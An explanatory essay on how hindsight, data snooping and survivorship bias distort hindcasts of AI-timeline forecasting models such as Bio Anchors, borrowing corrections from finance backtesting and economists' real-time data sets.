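# Look-ahead bias and data snooping in hindcasts of AI forecasting models

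## What a hindcast of an AI forecasting model is and why hindsight distorts it

A hindcast is a run of a forecasting model from a past date, called the vantage date. The person running it gives the model what people knew by that date and compares the forecast with what happened afterwards. Climate scientists use hindcasts to check their models, and people in finance use them, under the name "backtests", to check trading rules.

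Forecasting models of AI progress mostly try to predict when an event will happen, such as the arrival of transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, while AGI usually means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Waiting to see whether such a model is right can take decades. A hindcast is meant to test the model now, but whoever runs it in 2026 already knows that language models took off, that spending on computing rose sharply, and roughly which assumptions would have fitted. That knowledge can influence the data, the standard used to judge the model, the assumptions and the choice of which results to publish, even if nobody means to cheat.

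### From an amount of computation to a year

The best-known model of this kind is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and released in 2020 with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra treated computation as the bottleneck. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post that compares the model's inputs with answers from a forecasting tournament, describes the model's two parts. The first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and the second forecasts when some AI project could obtain that much.

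Nobody knows how much computation is required. Cotra took the human brain as a proof of concept and tried to count the computation that had gone into "training" it. That count has no single obvious interpretation, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains in its summary of the model, so Cotra used six, called biological anchors. In any model of this type, the anchor is the assumed quantity at which the target counts as reached, such as the computation needed to match a brain. One of the six adds up the computation in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. The anchors that account for most of the result start from a neural network roughly the size of a brain. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) explains these in lay terms as the cost of training a network about ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt needs days,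 weeks or months of thought. In 2021 that would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars. Cotra combined the six anchors into one probability distribution, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

The second half rests on three trends: the price of computation, the willingness of developers to spend, and algorithmic progress, which lets the same hardware achieve more. Effective compute combines them. It is the computation that goes into training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. When the effective compute that a project can afford reaches the required amount, the model has its date:

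$$\text{year} = \text{start} + \frac{\log_{10}(\text{required} / \text{current effective compute})}{\text{growth in orders of magnitude per year}}$$

The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is how many orders of magnitude the gap closes each year. Because the three trends multiply, their logarithms add. Suppose, for illustration, that spending grows 1.5-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, a year. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, according to Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). If the target requires 10^35 operations, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and takes 30 years to close, which gives a forecast of 2050. If growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude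 a year instead, the forecast becomes 2040. If growth stays at 0.4 but the requirement is a thousand times lower, it becomes 2042.

In the full model, the requirement is a distribution, so the output is a curve showing, for each year, the probability that the requirement is below what a project could then afford. The trends can also bend, since spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. But the simple version is enough to show why hindsight is dangerous. Suppose a hindcaster knows that a milestone arrived twelve years after the vantage date. A gap of six orders of magnitude with growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year gives exactly that date, as does a gap of nine with growth of 0.75, or a gap of twelve with growth of 1. Because one date cannot determine both the gap and the growth rate, someone who knows the date can reach it from almost any anchor by adjusting the growth rate a little.

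Tom Davidson's 2023 Takeoff Speeds model keeps this structure but makes the growth rate depend on AI itself. It uses two thresholds: AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. The abstract that Open Philanthropy published gives a best guess that the second requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Davidson interpolates between the thresholds, so each increase in effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, as the summary post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains. Some of those tasks are hardware and software research, and automating them makes effective compute grow faster, which leads to further automation. The growth rate in the formula above therefore rises as the gap closes instead of staying constant. According to Alexander, this change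 moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

### Scoring, rebuilding and rerunning

People use the language of "checking a model against the past" for three quite different exercises.

One approach is to score forecasts published at the time. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how well AI systems would do on standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Hindsight can't change a published forecast, but it can affect which forecasts people choose to score and how they interpret them. Even a published forecast may be hard to establish exactly. Alexander gives the Bio Anchors year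 of even odds as 2052 in his essay *Biological Anchors* and as 2053 in a later essay, while Karnofsky's summary gives about 2055. Cotra had warned readers of the draft that its estimates were "very much in flux".

A hindcast, in the strict sense, reconstructs a forecast that nobody made at the time. Bio Anchors, for example, did not exist in 2012. To work out what it would have predicted then, someone has to choose the compute requirement, compute prices, spending trend and rate of algorithmic progress that a forecaster in 2012 would have chosen, while already knowing what happened afterwards.

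A rerun puts new measurements into old equations. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures, the date came out at 2030. Alexander remarks that this "matches the current vibes". The comparison is with current opinion because 2030 had not happened yet. A rerun is a good way to find out which input threw a forecast off, but it doesn't show what anyone using the model would have forecast in 2020. A conditional hindcast also uses the true later values of some inputs, but it predicts an outcome already on record, so it tests the part of the model that was not given those values.

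### Look-ahead bias, data snooping and survivorship bias

Look-ahead bias is the error that occurs when a hindcast uses information that was not available at its vantage date. For example, Cotra's Bio Anchors model relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown for its estimate of algorithmic progress. They studied six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. A hindcast that runs Bio Anchors from 2015 with a rate derived from that paper uses information from 2020. This is easy to miss because the data start in 2012 and the rate looks like a fact about the period.

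Data snooping means choosing a model or its settings using the same data that are then used to test it. Every hindcast of AI progress needs a proxy, a measurable task or score that stands in for general AI progress. A hindcaster might try image recognition, board games and language modelling, then report the language modelling result because it gives the date closest to the truth. This would be data snooping even if every figure in the hindcast came from before the vantage date, because the hindcaster used the known outcome to choose the proxy.

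Survivorship bias arises when an analyst studies only the cases that lasted or succeeded. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) points out that the history of AI did not look like the history of large neural networks in 2007, as it does today. That year's winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 models from about half a dozen statistical families. Nobody then had a standard way of turning far more computation into better results. A hindcast from 2007 that fits its trend only to the predecessors of today's systems leaves out the methods that a forecaster at the time would have had good reason to include.

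Ordinary forecast error shows up as a gap between forecast and outcome, as when Cotra, working from the evidence available in 2020, underestimated algorithmic progress. The three biases tend to close that gap in the hindcast but not in the next real forecast, so the model appears more skilful than it is. More runs do not remove these biases. Independent errors tend to average out over many forecasts, but a hindcaster who tries more settings gets more chances to find one that fits. Quantitative finance has developed ways to measure this problem.

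### The argument over Bio Anchors and the past

The question of how well Bio Anchors fit the past came up in December 2021, in the most prominent attack on the model. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, wrote the essay as a dialogue, including the lines of an imagined Open Philanthropy.

The dialogue contains a rough hindcast of its own. The imagined foundation holds that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Yudkowsky argues that, if this rate held in the past, techniques from before 2017 should have been enough to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice its computation. Methods from 2006 should have been enough to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players a decade later. He clearly believes neither. The imagined foundation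 protests that its model "does a great job of retrodicting past reality", meaning that the model reproduces the past when run from an earlier date. Yudkowsky's character asks how, but Yudkowsky supplies no answer, noting only that he cannot predict what the foundation would say.

Another objection is that a person who knows the outcome can look over a thousand possible trends, find one that ran smoothly, and claim that events happened on trend, although nobody at the time had singled that trend out. A theory can also have informal parameters, settings that its users argue over case by case, and knowing the result biases those arguments. Yudkowsky allows that Bio Anchors might avoid this problem and permit only one reading of the past, but he does not see how anyone could get a good fit from it without hindsight.

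The objection seems right, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's own test. He picked GPT-2 and Go knowing that the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and deep learning had arrived in between, so he tested the assumption of smooth algorithmic progress where it would look worst. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level machines for about 2010. Yudkowsky's imagined opponents make the related complaint that his own principles, applied at the time, would apparently have led Moravec to expect them sooner. Yudkowsky grants that this criticism has some weight.

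The line about retrodicting the past came from outside Open Philanthropy, but Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, had made a milder claim in the lay summary that August, calling the analysis "fully consistent" with what AI systems had shown over the previous decade or two. There was little evidence to support this. On the model's scale, large networks from before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and an intern who informally compared the two concluded that AI could apparently do the most impressive things honeybees do. This provides some check on the model, but the model's requirement was spread over 20 orders of magnitude, most of it out of reach for decades, so it would be consistent with almost any past in which transformative AI had failed to appear.

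Karnofsky replied about three weeks after the essay came out, but did not answer its "How so?". Karnofsky mainly argued that Bio Anchors works better as a bound than as an exact date, because by the time somebody can afford the brute-force route, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a less expensive one. Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. Judged against Karnofsky's own median of around 2060 for transformative AI, it looked impressive compared with the common view that nothing of the kind was near. This judges an old forecast by a newer one, which is weaker evidence than judging it by an outcome.

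In his reply, Karnofsky remarked in passing that an estimate like Cotra's would have made little sense in 1990, because people lacked the information for it. If so, a hindcaster who sets the model's start date too far back would have to invent its inputs. Treating the estimate as a bound, which the reply also raises, changes the scoring, because an early arrival counts against a central estimate but not against a latest plausible date. Cotra's report acknowledged the argument for a bound but settled on "a rough central estimate". A hindcaster who chooses between the two only after seeing the result can count a miss as a success.

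### What validation the field has

More than four years later, the field still had little answer to "How so?". Sarma and colleagues discuss the problem in a chapter of their April 2026 report for the research organisation RAND. AGI had not arrived, so nobody had a track record of predicting it. A good record on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a system will pass 90 per cent on a given test by a given year, does not necessarily carry over to long-term, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 older AI predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed.

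This account also identifies problems specific to compute-based models. Estimates of the brain's computational capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Single teams or individuals build the models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computation as a highly robust signal, but rate predictions of a specific year as a poor one because they lack a track record and are sensitive to parameters, a sensitivity the dating formula also suggests.

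Under the heading "Adversarial Validation of Forecasting Models" they make four proposals:

1. Independent researchers should replicate Bio Anchors and similar models, and vary the key parameters to see which ones move the date most.
2. Others should build competing models with different structures, to find out whether agreement among the existing ones reflects a real signal or a shared blind spot.
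3. Red teams, groups with the job of attacking a piece of work, should question the assumptions of leading forecasts and construct scenarios in which the predictions break down.
4. Someone should document the parameter choices of the main frameworks side by side, Bio Anchors and Davidson's model among them.

These four proposals are sensible, but they concern how a model is built and what it assumes, and none involves running a model from a past date. Neither the chapter on validation nor the chapter with the proposals mentions hindcasts. The closest is a recommendation in the summary to compare predictions with outcomes systematically as evidence accumulates. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would produce forecasts free of hindsight, but slowly, and on questions much nearer than the arrival of AGI. People keep wanting hindcasts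 because one can cover fifteen years in an afternoon. The fourth proposal would help with hindcasts too, because if the original settings were recorded, any reader could see where a hindcaster had departed from them.

### The choices a hindcaster makes

Someone running Bio Anchors as if from 2014 first has to work out which prices, datasets and papers existed then, and in what form. The strict standard is point-in-time data, meaning data exactly as they stood on the date, without later revisions or additions. The hindcaster also has to find a way to keep their memory of the following twelve years from influencing their judgement calls.

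The hindcaster next chooses a proxy for the model to predict. It has to be something that has already happened, such as reaching a particular score in language modelling, and the hindcaster should explain why a forecaster in 2014 would have chosen it. Someone who picks the proxy with hindsight can still get a flattering result, even if they do every later step carefully.

The hindcaster next chooses the assumptions, which are an anchor for the chosen proxy and growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. The proxy and these assumptions together make up a variant, one full set of choices for running the model. Most hindcasters run more than one variant, so they have to decide how many to report, and whether to include the ones that missed by a decade alongside the one that came within a year.

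How good a hindcast appears also depends on the choice of vantage dates and how the errors are scored. A run from 2014 may do well while runs from 2010 and 2018 do badly, and a reader who sees only the 2014 run can't tell. A three-year error may be excellent or poor, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, how wide a range it gave, and how accurate a much simpler method, such as extending a straight line, would have been from the same date.

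## What quantitative finance learned about misleading backtests

Investment firms backtest a trading strategy before they commit money to it, but strategies that did well in backtests often disappoint afterwards. Finance researchers have spent decades working out why. Unlike AI forecasters, they had new market prices every trading day and could use a computer to try thousands of strategies on them. They could therefore measure how much each bias adds to a result, while researchers in other fields could often only warn about it.

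### Buying next decade's winners

Suppose a fund manager at the end of 2006 wants to backtest a strategy on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, over the previous six years. The obvious way is to download the current list of members, fetch six years of prices for each company and run the strategy. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) measured how using the current list affects the result. It compared two imaginary one-dollar investments, both held for six years from January 2001. The first dollar was split equally among the 500 companies in the index at the end of December 2006, and the second went into the 500 companies in the index in January 2001.

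The first portfolio earned 6.4 per cent a year and the second 2.3 per cent, for total gains of roughly 45 and 15 per cent. The first also had a much higher Sharpe ratio, 0.4 against 0.1. This ratio is the usual measure of return for the risk taken, and is calculated by dividing the average return above that of a safe asset by how much the returns vary. Neither portfolio involved any skill, and they differed only in the list used. The index keeps the largest companies, so a company whose shares collapsed in 2003 had probably dropped out by 2006, while a fast-growing one had come in. Buying the 2006 list in 2001 therefore avoids most of the collapses.

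Even professional analysts made the obvious mistake of using an index's current membership list, because it was the one they had. The standard commercial databases did not record changes in index membership, and Standard & Poor's itself supplied lists only from January 2000. Daniel and colleagues needed two academic databases to recover the membership on any given date.

The size of the error also varied a great deal, so an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. For eight ten-year periods from 1926 to 2006, the same study compared the returns of the 500 companies that were largest at the start of each period with those of the 500 that were largest at the end. The group chosen with hindsight had higher returns in every period, by as much as 8 percentage points a year, but in the first two periods the difference in average returns was too small to tell from chance.

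The study ends with a test that works even when the source of the bias is unknown. Daniel and colleagues simulated traders who traded at random in the 2006 list of companies, holding each stock for about nine days. Ten of these random traders earned an average of 9.1 per cent a year from 2001 to 2006, with a Sharpe ratio of about 2, and easily beat the index. An analyst can run the same test on any dataset, using random strategies that trade about as often and invest about as much as the real one. Later information in the data helps both, so only the real strategy's margin over the random ones is evidence for it. But if the analyst designed the strategy with the outcome in mind, the random traders don't share that advantage, and the test can't distinguish hindsight from skill.

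### Funds that disappeared

Fund companies close or merge funds that do badly, and many commercial databases then drop them. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) studied the effect of this using a database of all known diversified American share funds from January 1962 to December 1995. Of its 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, mostly through mergers and liquidations. The funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4 per cent a year.

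Leaving them out inflates the average by less than that, since they are a minority of funds. The inflation grew with the length of the period studied, from 0.07 per cent a year in one-year samples to about 1 per cent in samples longer than 15 years. In an earlier draft, Carhart (1997) put it at 0.43 per cent for five-year samples.

A longer record gives a more biased average because funds usually close after several bad years, rarely after one. Suppose a company reviews each fund annually on its past three years. A return from the final year of the sample has been through one review, whereas a return from ten years earlier has been through three. The longer the sample, the larger the share of returns that have passed all three reviews. Carhart and colleagues prove that if funds closed based on a single year's return, the bias would be the same for any length of sample.

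They also found that survivorship bias worked against the researcher in one case. Evidence that good funds stay good was weaker in studies that used only surviving funds. This makes sense because a poor fund that stays poor tends to vanish, so the poor funds left in the data are disproportionately those that recovered. The direction of survivorship bias therefore depends on the question being studied.

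Even this database had no returns for 53 of the funds, which had probably failed too, so the true bias is likely to be somewhat larger. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, an analysis by a fund company, found that the bias still overstated the median fund's returns by 0.60 per cent a year between 1991 and 2020. Companies also disappear. Daniel and colleagues looked at about 26,900 American companies listed between 1926 and 2006 and found that a quarter of the names had gone after 3.3 years and three quarters after 14.

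### The best of many worthless strategies

An old fraud shows how data snooping works. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The swindler drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) argue in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that an analyst who tries many strategies and reports only the best is doing something similar, usually without meaning to.

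They give a formula for how good the best one will look. Take a strategy with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its measured Sharpe ratio over one year still varies by chance, approximately like a draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the analyst tries N such strategies and the results are independent, the expected best is approximately

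$$E[\max{}_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\, Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N e}\right]$$

Here Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. The first term uses the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. The second uses a higher level, because the best draw is sometimes well above the first level.

For N = 10, the positions on the curve for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.963 are 1.28 and 1.79, so the result is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57. For N = 100, the positions are 2.33 and 2.68, and the result is 2.53. An analyst who tries ten worthless strategies on a year of data should therefore expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio above 1.5, which most investors would consider very good. Trying ninety more adds only about one point, less than the first ten added.

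More data helps, because luck averages out. The chance variation in an annualised Sharpe ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so over y years the expected best is the figure above divided by √y. Turning this round gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to score no more than some chosen Sharpe ratio S:

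$$\text{minimum years} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max{}_N]}{S}\right)^2$$

For S = 1, the formulas give:

| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio in one year | Minimum backtest length, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

With five years of data, an analyst who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio above 1 by luck alone. That number is easy to exceed, since a strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions. Bailey and colleagues treat the minimum backtest length as necessary but not sufficient, because a backtest can meet it and still be overfitted, meaning tuned to accidents of the past that won't recur.

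They also ran a search like those analysts run in practice, using about four years of random daily prices. They looked for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of entry, the holding period, the point at which to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the search put the probability that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1 per cent, although the prices contained no pattern. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) later described a rule that had a ratio of 1.59 on one batch of random prices and −0.18 on the next.

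Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio, which builds this correction into the score. An ordinary test estimates how likely it is that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero. The deflated version replaces zero with the ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies. That threshold is the expected maximum from the formula above, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. If an analyst ran 100 independent trials and their ratios had a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold would be about 1, so a strategy with a ratio of 1 would do no better than the best result expected by luck. The calculation also allows for the length of the record and for returns that don't follow a bell curve, as CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, notes in a lay explanation. Many strategies earn small steady gains and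 occasionally lose a great deal, which makes them look safer over a short record than they are. Harvey and Liu (2013) also correct for multiple testing, using a "haircut" that reduces a reported Sharpe ratio according to the number of tests behind it.

All of these corrections need N, the number of trials. Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts almost never report it, and say that readers cannot assess the risk of overfitting without it.

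### White's Reality Check

Counting strategies overstates the problem when the strategies are similar. Rules based on 20-day and 21-day price averages, for example, are barely two separate tries. Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) introduced a test of whether the best model in a search really beats a simple benchmark. The test accounts for similarity between strategies without requiring an estimate of how many are independent.

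1. The analyst chooses a benchmark and a way of scoring forecasts. For each model k and each of n days, the analyst calculates how much better or worse the model did than the benchmark, then averages over the days. Call the average f̄ₖ.
2. The analyst finds the best model and records its advantage, V = max √n f̄ₖ, where the maximum runs over all the models tried, including the failures.
3. A computer builds an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. It draws them in short runs of consecutive days, so that any connection between one day and the next survives. Every model gets the same artificial days, and the computer works out each model's new average, f̄ₖ*.
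4. The computer subtracts each model's real average from its artificial one and takes the best result, V* = max √n (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ). The subtraction removes whatever advantage the model had, so V* shows how good the winner would look if no model were better than the benchmark.
5. After 500 or 1,000 repetitions, the share of V* values that exceed V is the p-value, the probability of seeing a winner this good through luck.

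Every model runs on the same artificial days, so the results of two nearly identical models rise and fall together, and the second adds almost nothing to the maximum. The procedure's penalty for trying many models therefore grows mainly with their variety.

White tested the Reality Check on daily forecasts of the S&P 500. He took 29 indicators of the kind commodity traders use and built a model from every possible set of three, which made 3,654 models. The benchmark assumed that the future would resemble the average of the past. Over 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best model predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7 per cent of the time, against 50.8 per cent for the benchmark. If White had tested that model as though it were the only one, the p-value would have been 0.0036, which most researchers would have reported as a discovery. The Reality Check's p-value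 was 0.2040, meaning that a search of this kind would find a model that good about one time in five even if none of the models had any value.

The p-value rose only gradually as the search went on because the models' forecasts were highly correlated. White takes this as a sign that a long search does not necessarily hide a real effect.

*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) then applied the method to trading rules that earlier researchers had studied. Those researchers had also resampled the data, but acknowledged that they could not compute a joint test of all the rules because the results for different rules depend on one another.

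White also saw that the correction should cover other people's searches, since everyone studies the same market history. To continue another researcher's search, a second researcher needs only the data, the benchmark, the first researcher's values of V and V*, and the recipe for the random draws. The first researcher can keep the models secret. However, this approach requires researchers to pool their failures, which they have little incentive to do.

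### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different approach tests whether the analyst's method of picking strategies works at all. If the strategy that did best in one part of the record is usually mediocre in the rest, the analyst is choosing based on noise. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) turned this into a calculation that requires the returns of every strategy the analyst tried, over the same dates.

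Suppose that an analyst tried four strategies, W, X, Y and Z, and divides the record into four equal blocks of time. The invented returns, in per cent, are:

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 10 |
| X | 0 | 7 | 1 | −5 | 3 |
| Y | −2 | −2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

W has the highest total, so an ordinary backtest would select it. To check that choice, the analyst goes through all six ways to choose two of the four blocks. Each time, the analyst finds the strategy with the highest total on the chosen pair and looks up its rank on the other pair.

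| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Its rank on the other two blocks | Below the median? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | W | 3rd of 4 | Yes |
| A and C | W | 2nd of 4 | No |
| A and D | W | 4th of 4 | Yes |
| B and C | X | 4th of 4 | Yes |
| B and D | Z | 2nd of 4 | No |
| C and D | Y | 4th of 4 | Yes |

The winner fell below the median in four cases out of six, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67 per cent. The analyst would have done better by picking a strategy at random. W's place is due to block A. Whenever that block is among those used for choosing, W wins and then does worse on the remaining blocks. Z, which never had a spectacular period, comes second or third on every pair of blocks except B and D, where it comes first.

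Real applications use more blocks. With 16 there are 12,870 splits, and the paper suggests rejecting a strategy if the probability is above 5 per cent. The paper also tests the method on artificial data with known answers, using 100 strategies over 1,000 days. When no strategy had any skill, the probability was close to 1. When one had a Sharpe ratio of 1, the probability was still between 0.7 and 0.8, because a lucky worthless strategy usually beat the good one on a given half of the record. When the good strategy had a ratio of 2, the probability dropped to between 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the number of strategies raised the probability slightly in the last two cases, and doubling the length of the record lowered it a lot.

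The method's result depends on which strategies the analyst includes. Leaving out failed strategies makes the winner's rank look better than it should, and so does adding hopeless ones. The estimated probability of overfitting can also be misleadingly high when all the strategies are good and perform about equally well, because the winner will then often land below the median even though any of them would have made money. An analyst who keeps adjusting strategies until the probability looks low is overfitting to that probability.

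### What an AI hindcaster can borrow

The index-membership study is the easiest to copy. A hindcaster can run a model once with today's data and once with point-in-time data, and the gap between the two forecast dates shows how far the later information in today's data moved the result. To adapt the random-trader comparison, the hindcaster can draw the compute requirement and growth rates at random from ranges that people considered reasonable at the vantage date, run the model a few thousand times, and count how often random settings land as close to the truth as the reported ones. If a third of them do, the reported fit is weak evidence for the reported settings. Both calculations work even with only one outcome, because they compare runs of the model with each other. The weak point is the choice of ranges, because whoever makes it already knows the outcome.

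Survivorship bias is harder to correct. Carhart and colleagues could measure it because someone had reconstructed the histories of funds that had closed. AI research has no comparable record of abandoned methods and benchmarks, so a hindcaster would have to build a partial one from the papers and surveys of the time.

Most methods for detecting data snooping need many outcomes. White had 758 days of forecasts, while a hindcast of AI progress might have three milestones. There are only ten ways to draw three milestones from three with repeats allowed, so resampling them reveals almost nothing about the role of luck. Splitting them into blocks is no better, because each half would contain only one or two events. The milestones also aren't independent, because the growth in computing after 2012 helped image recognition, Go and language modelling alike. Running the model from ten vantage dates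 towards one milestone doesn't help either, because it produces ten errors from a single outcome. For models that predict when one distant event will arrive, the Reality Check and the probability of overfitting are useful only as reminders of the risk. They could be calculated meaningfully for a model that forecasts scores on dozens of tests every few months.

The expected-maximum formula carries over only in part. The best of many tries looks good by luck whatever the score, so a hindcaster could rework the arithmetic for the smallest error, measured in years. But the formula expresses luck as a multiple of the chance variation in a single try. In finance, theory gives that variation from the length of the record. A hindcaster with three milestones has to assume it, and the answer will depend heavily on the assumption. The minimum backtest length carries over even less well, because it counts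 years of continuous trading, whereas a hindcast from 2010 makes only one prediction over the whole period. Its general lesson still applies, which is that very few variants can safely be tried on a short record. The deflated Sharpe ratio can't be calculated without a series of returns, but a reader can still follow its example and demand a better fit from someone who tried more settings.

Tries are also harder to count in AI hindcasts than in finance. A trading firm's software can log every backtest, even if the firm never publishes the log. But a forecaster can consider an anchor, see roughly that it would give 2080, and move on without leaving a record, so any count of the variants tried involves some guesswork.

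A more serious problem is that all the corrections for snooping start from the list of candidates. They test whether the winner was lucky compared with the others on the list, so they miss any advantage that all the candidates share. If a hindcaster in 2026 considers only variants built around language models, all of them may fit both halves of the record, which would make the estimated probability of overfitting reassuringly low. Bailey and colleagues concede that their method can't detect when a backtest used data from after the decision date. They also raise five objections to the common practice of holding back part of the data for a final test. One is that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the held-back years and may use that knowledge without noticing. For AI this is probably the main objection, since anybody who runs a hindcast now has lived through the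 test period, and a language model used as the forecaster may have been trained on text about it.

The comparison with finance may be less apt where the effects in AI are large. Financial signals are faint because competition wears away any pattern that makes money. Bailey and colleagues remark that Newton needed no statistical test for gravitation, because the effect was so much larger than the noise. Growth in training computation is also a large effect, visible over many years without a Reality Check. This is a fair defence of the inputs to a model like Bio Anchors, but it gives much less support to the step from computation to a date, which depends on an anchor that researchers have very few outcomes to test. Overfitted trading strategies can also do worse than average afterwards, because market gains often reverse, but this probably doesn't apply to AI forecasting. An overfitted AI forecasting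 model's hindcast gives no grounds for trusting it more than an untested model, but there is no obvious reason why it should do worse.

Daniel and colleagues doubt that anyone can be certain they have removed every bias from a backtest. They point to earthquake researchers, who had come to accept that only forecasts made in real time can test a model safely. Bailey and colleagues praise a clean example from finance, in which Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on new data six months later. Six months of trading gives about 125 new daily returns, but a model that predicts the year of transformative AI might get no new outcome in that time.

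## Keeping later information out of the data and the analyst

A hindcast can go wrong before anyone chooses an anchor or a growth rate, because today's figures for 2014 often differ from those available in 2014. The person choosing the assumptions also has information from after 2014, as does any language model used in that person's place. Economists have worked longest on the data problem, and their solution is the easiest to copy.

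### Figures that change after the fact

Government statisticians publish a first estimate of a quarter's output within weeks and revise it as fuller surveys and censuses arrive. Anyone who downloads the series today gets the revised figures, so a forecasting model tested on them starts from numbers that nobody had. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, describes the remedy, a real-time data set, which keeps every version of the figures as it stood on a given date. This small part of the American one shows total output in billions of constant dollars:

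| Quarter measured | As seen in November 1965 | As seen in February 1966 | As seen in May 1966 | As seen in February 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1965 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
| Fourth quarter of 1965 | Not yet published | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
| First quarter of 1966 | Not yet published | Not yet published | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

Each column holds point-in-time data, and each row shows how one figure changed. The jump in the 2008 column means little because it mostly reflects a switch to a later year's prices. But estimated output growth between the third and fourth quarters of 1965 also rose, from 1.4 per cent in the February 1966 data to 1.9 per cent in the May 1966 data and 2.4 per cent in the 2008 data.

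Revisions can continue for decades. Consumer spending in the second quarter of 1973 first appeared to have grown by 0.8 per cent. Statisticians put the figure at −0.5 per cent in 1976, −1.3 per cent in 1982 and −0.2 per cent in 2003. Averages over several years can change too. Croushore reports that growth in consumer spending from 1975 to 1979 averaged 4.4 per cent a year in the data available in 1985, but 3.9 per cent in the data available in 1991.

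Statisticians revise data when they get new information about a quantity or when they change how they define or calculate it. Croushore and Stark (2002), in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?*, call the second kind structural revisions. A hindcaster can easily miss structural revisions because the series usually keeps its name.

The best-known case in which revised figures changed a conclusion concerns the American index of leading indicators, which combines series that tend to turn before the whole economy does, such as share prices and housing permits. The revised index helped to predict industrial production. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, repeated the exercise with the versions forecasters had at the time, and the index no longer improved the predictions. Its compilers had revised the numbers and also changed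 the list of components over the years. Croushore thinks the finished index predicts past recessions well only because its compilers built it to explain them.

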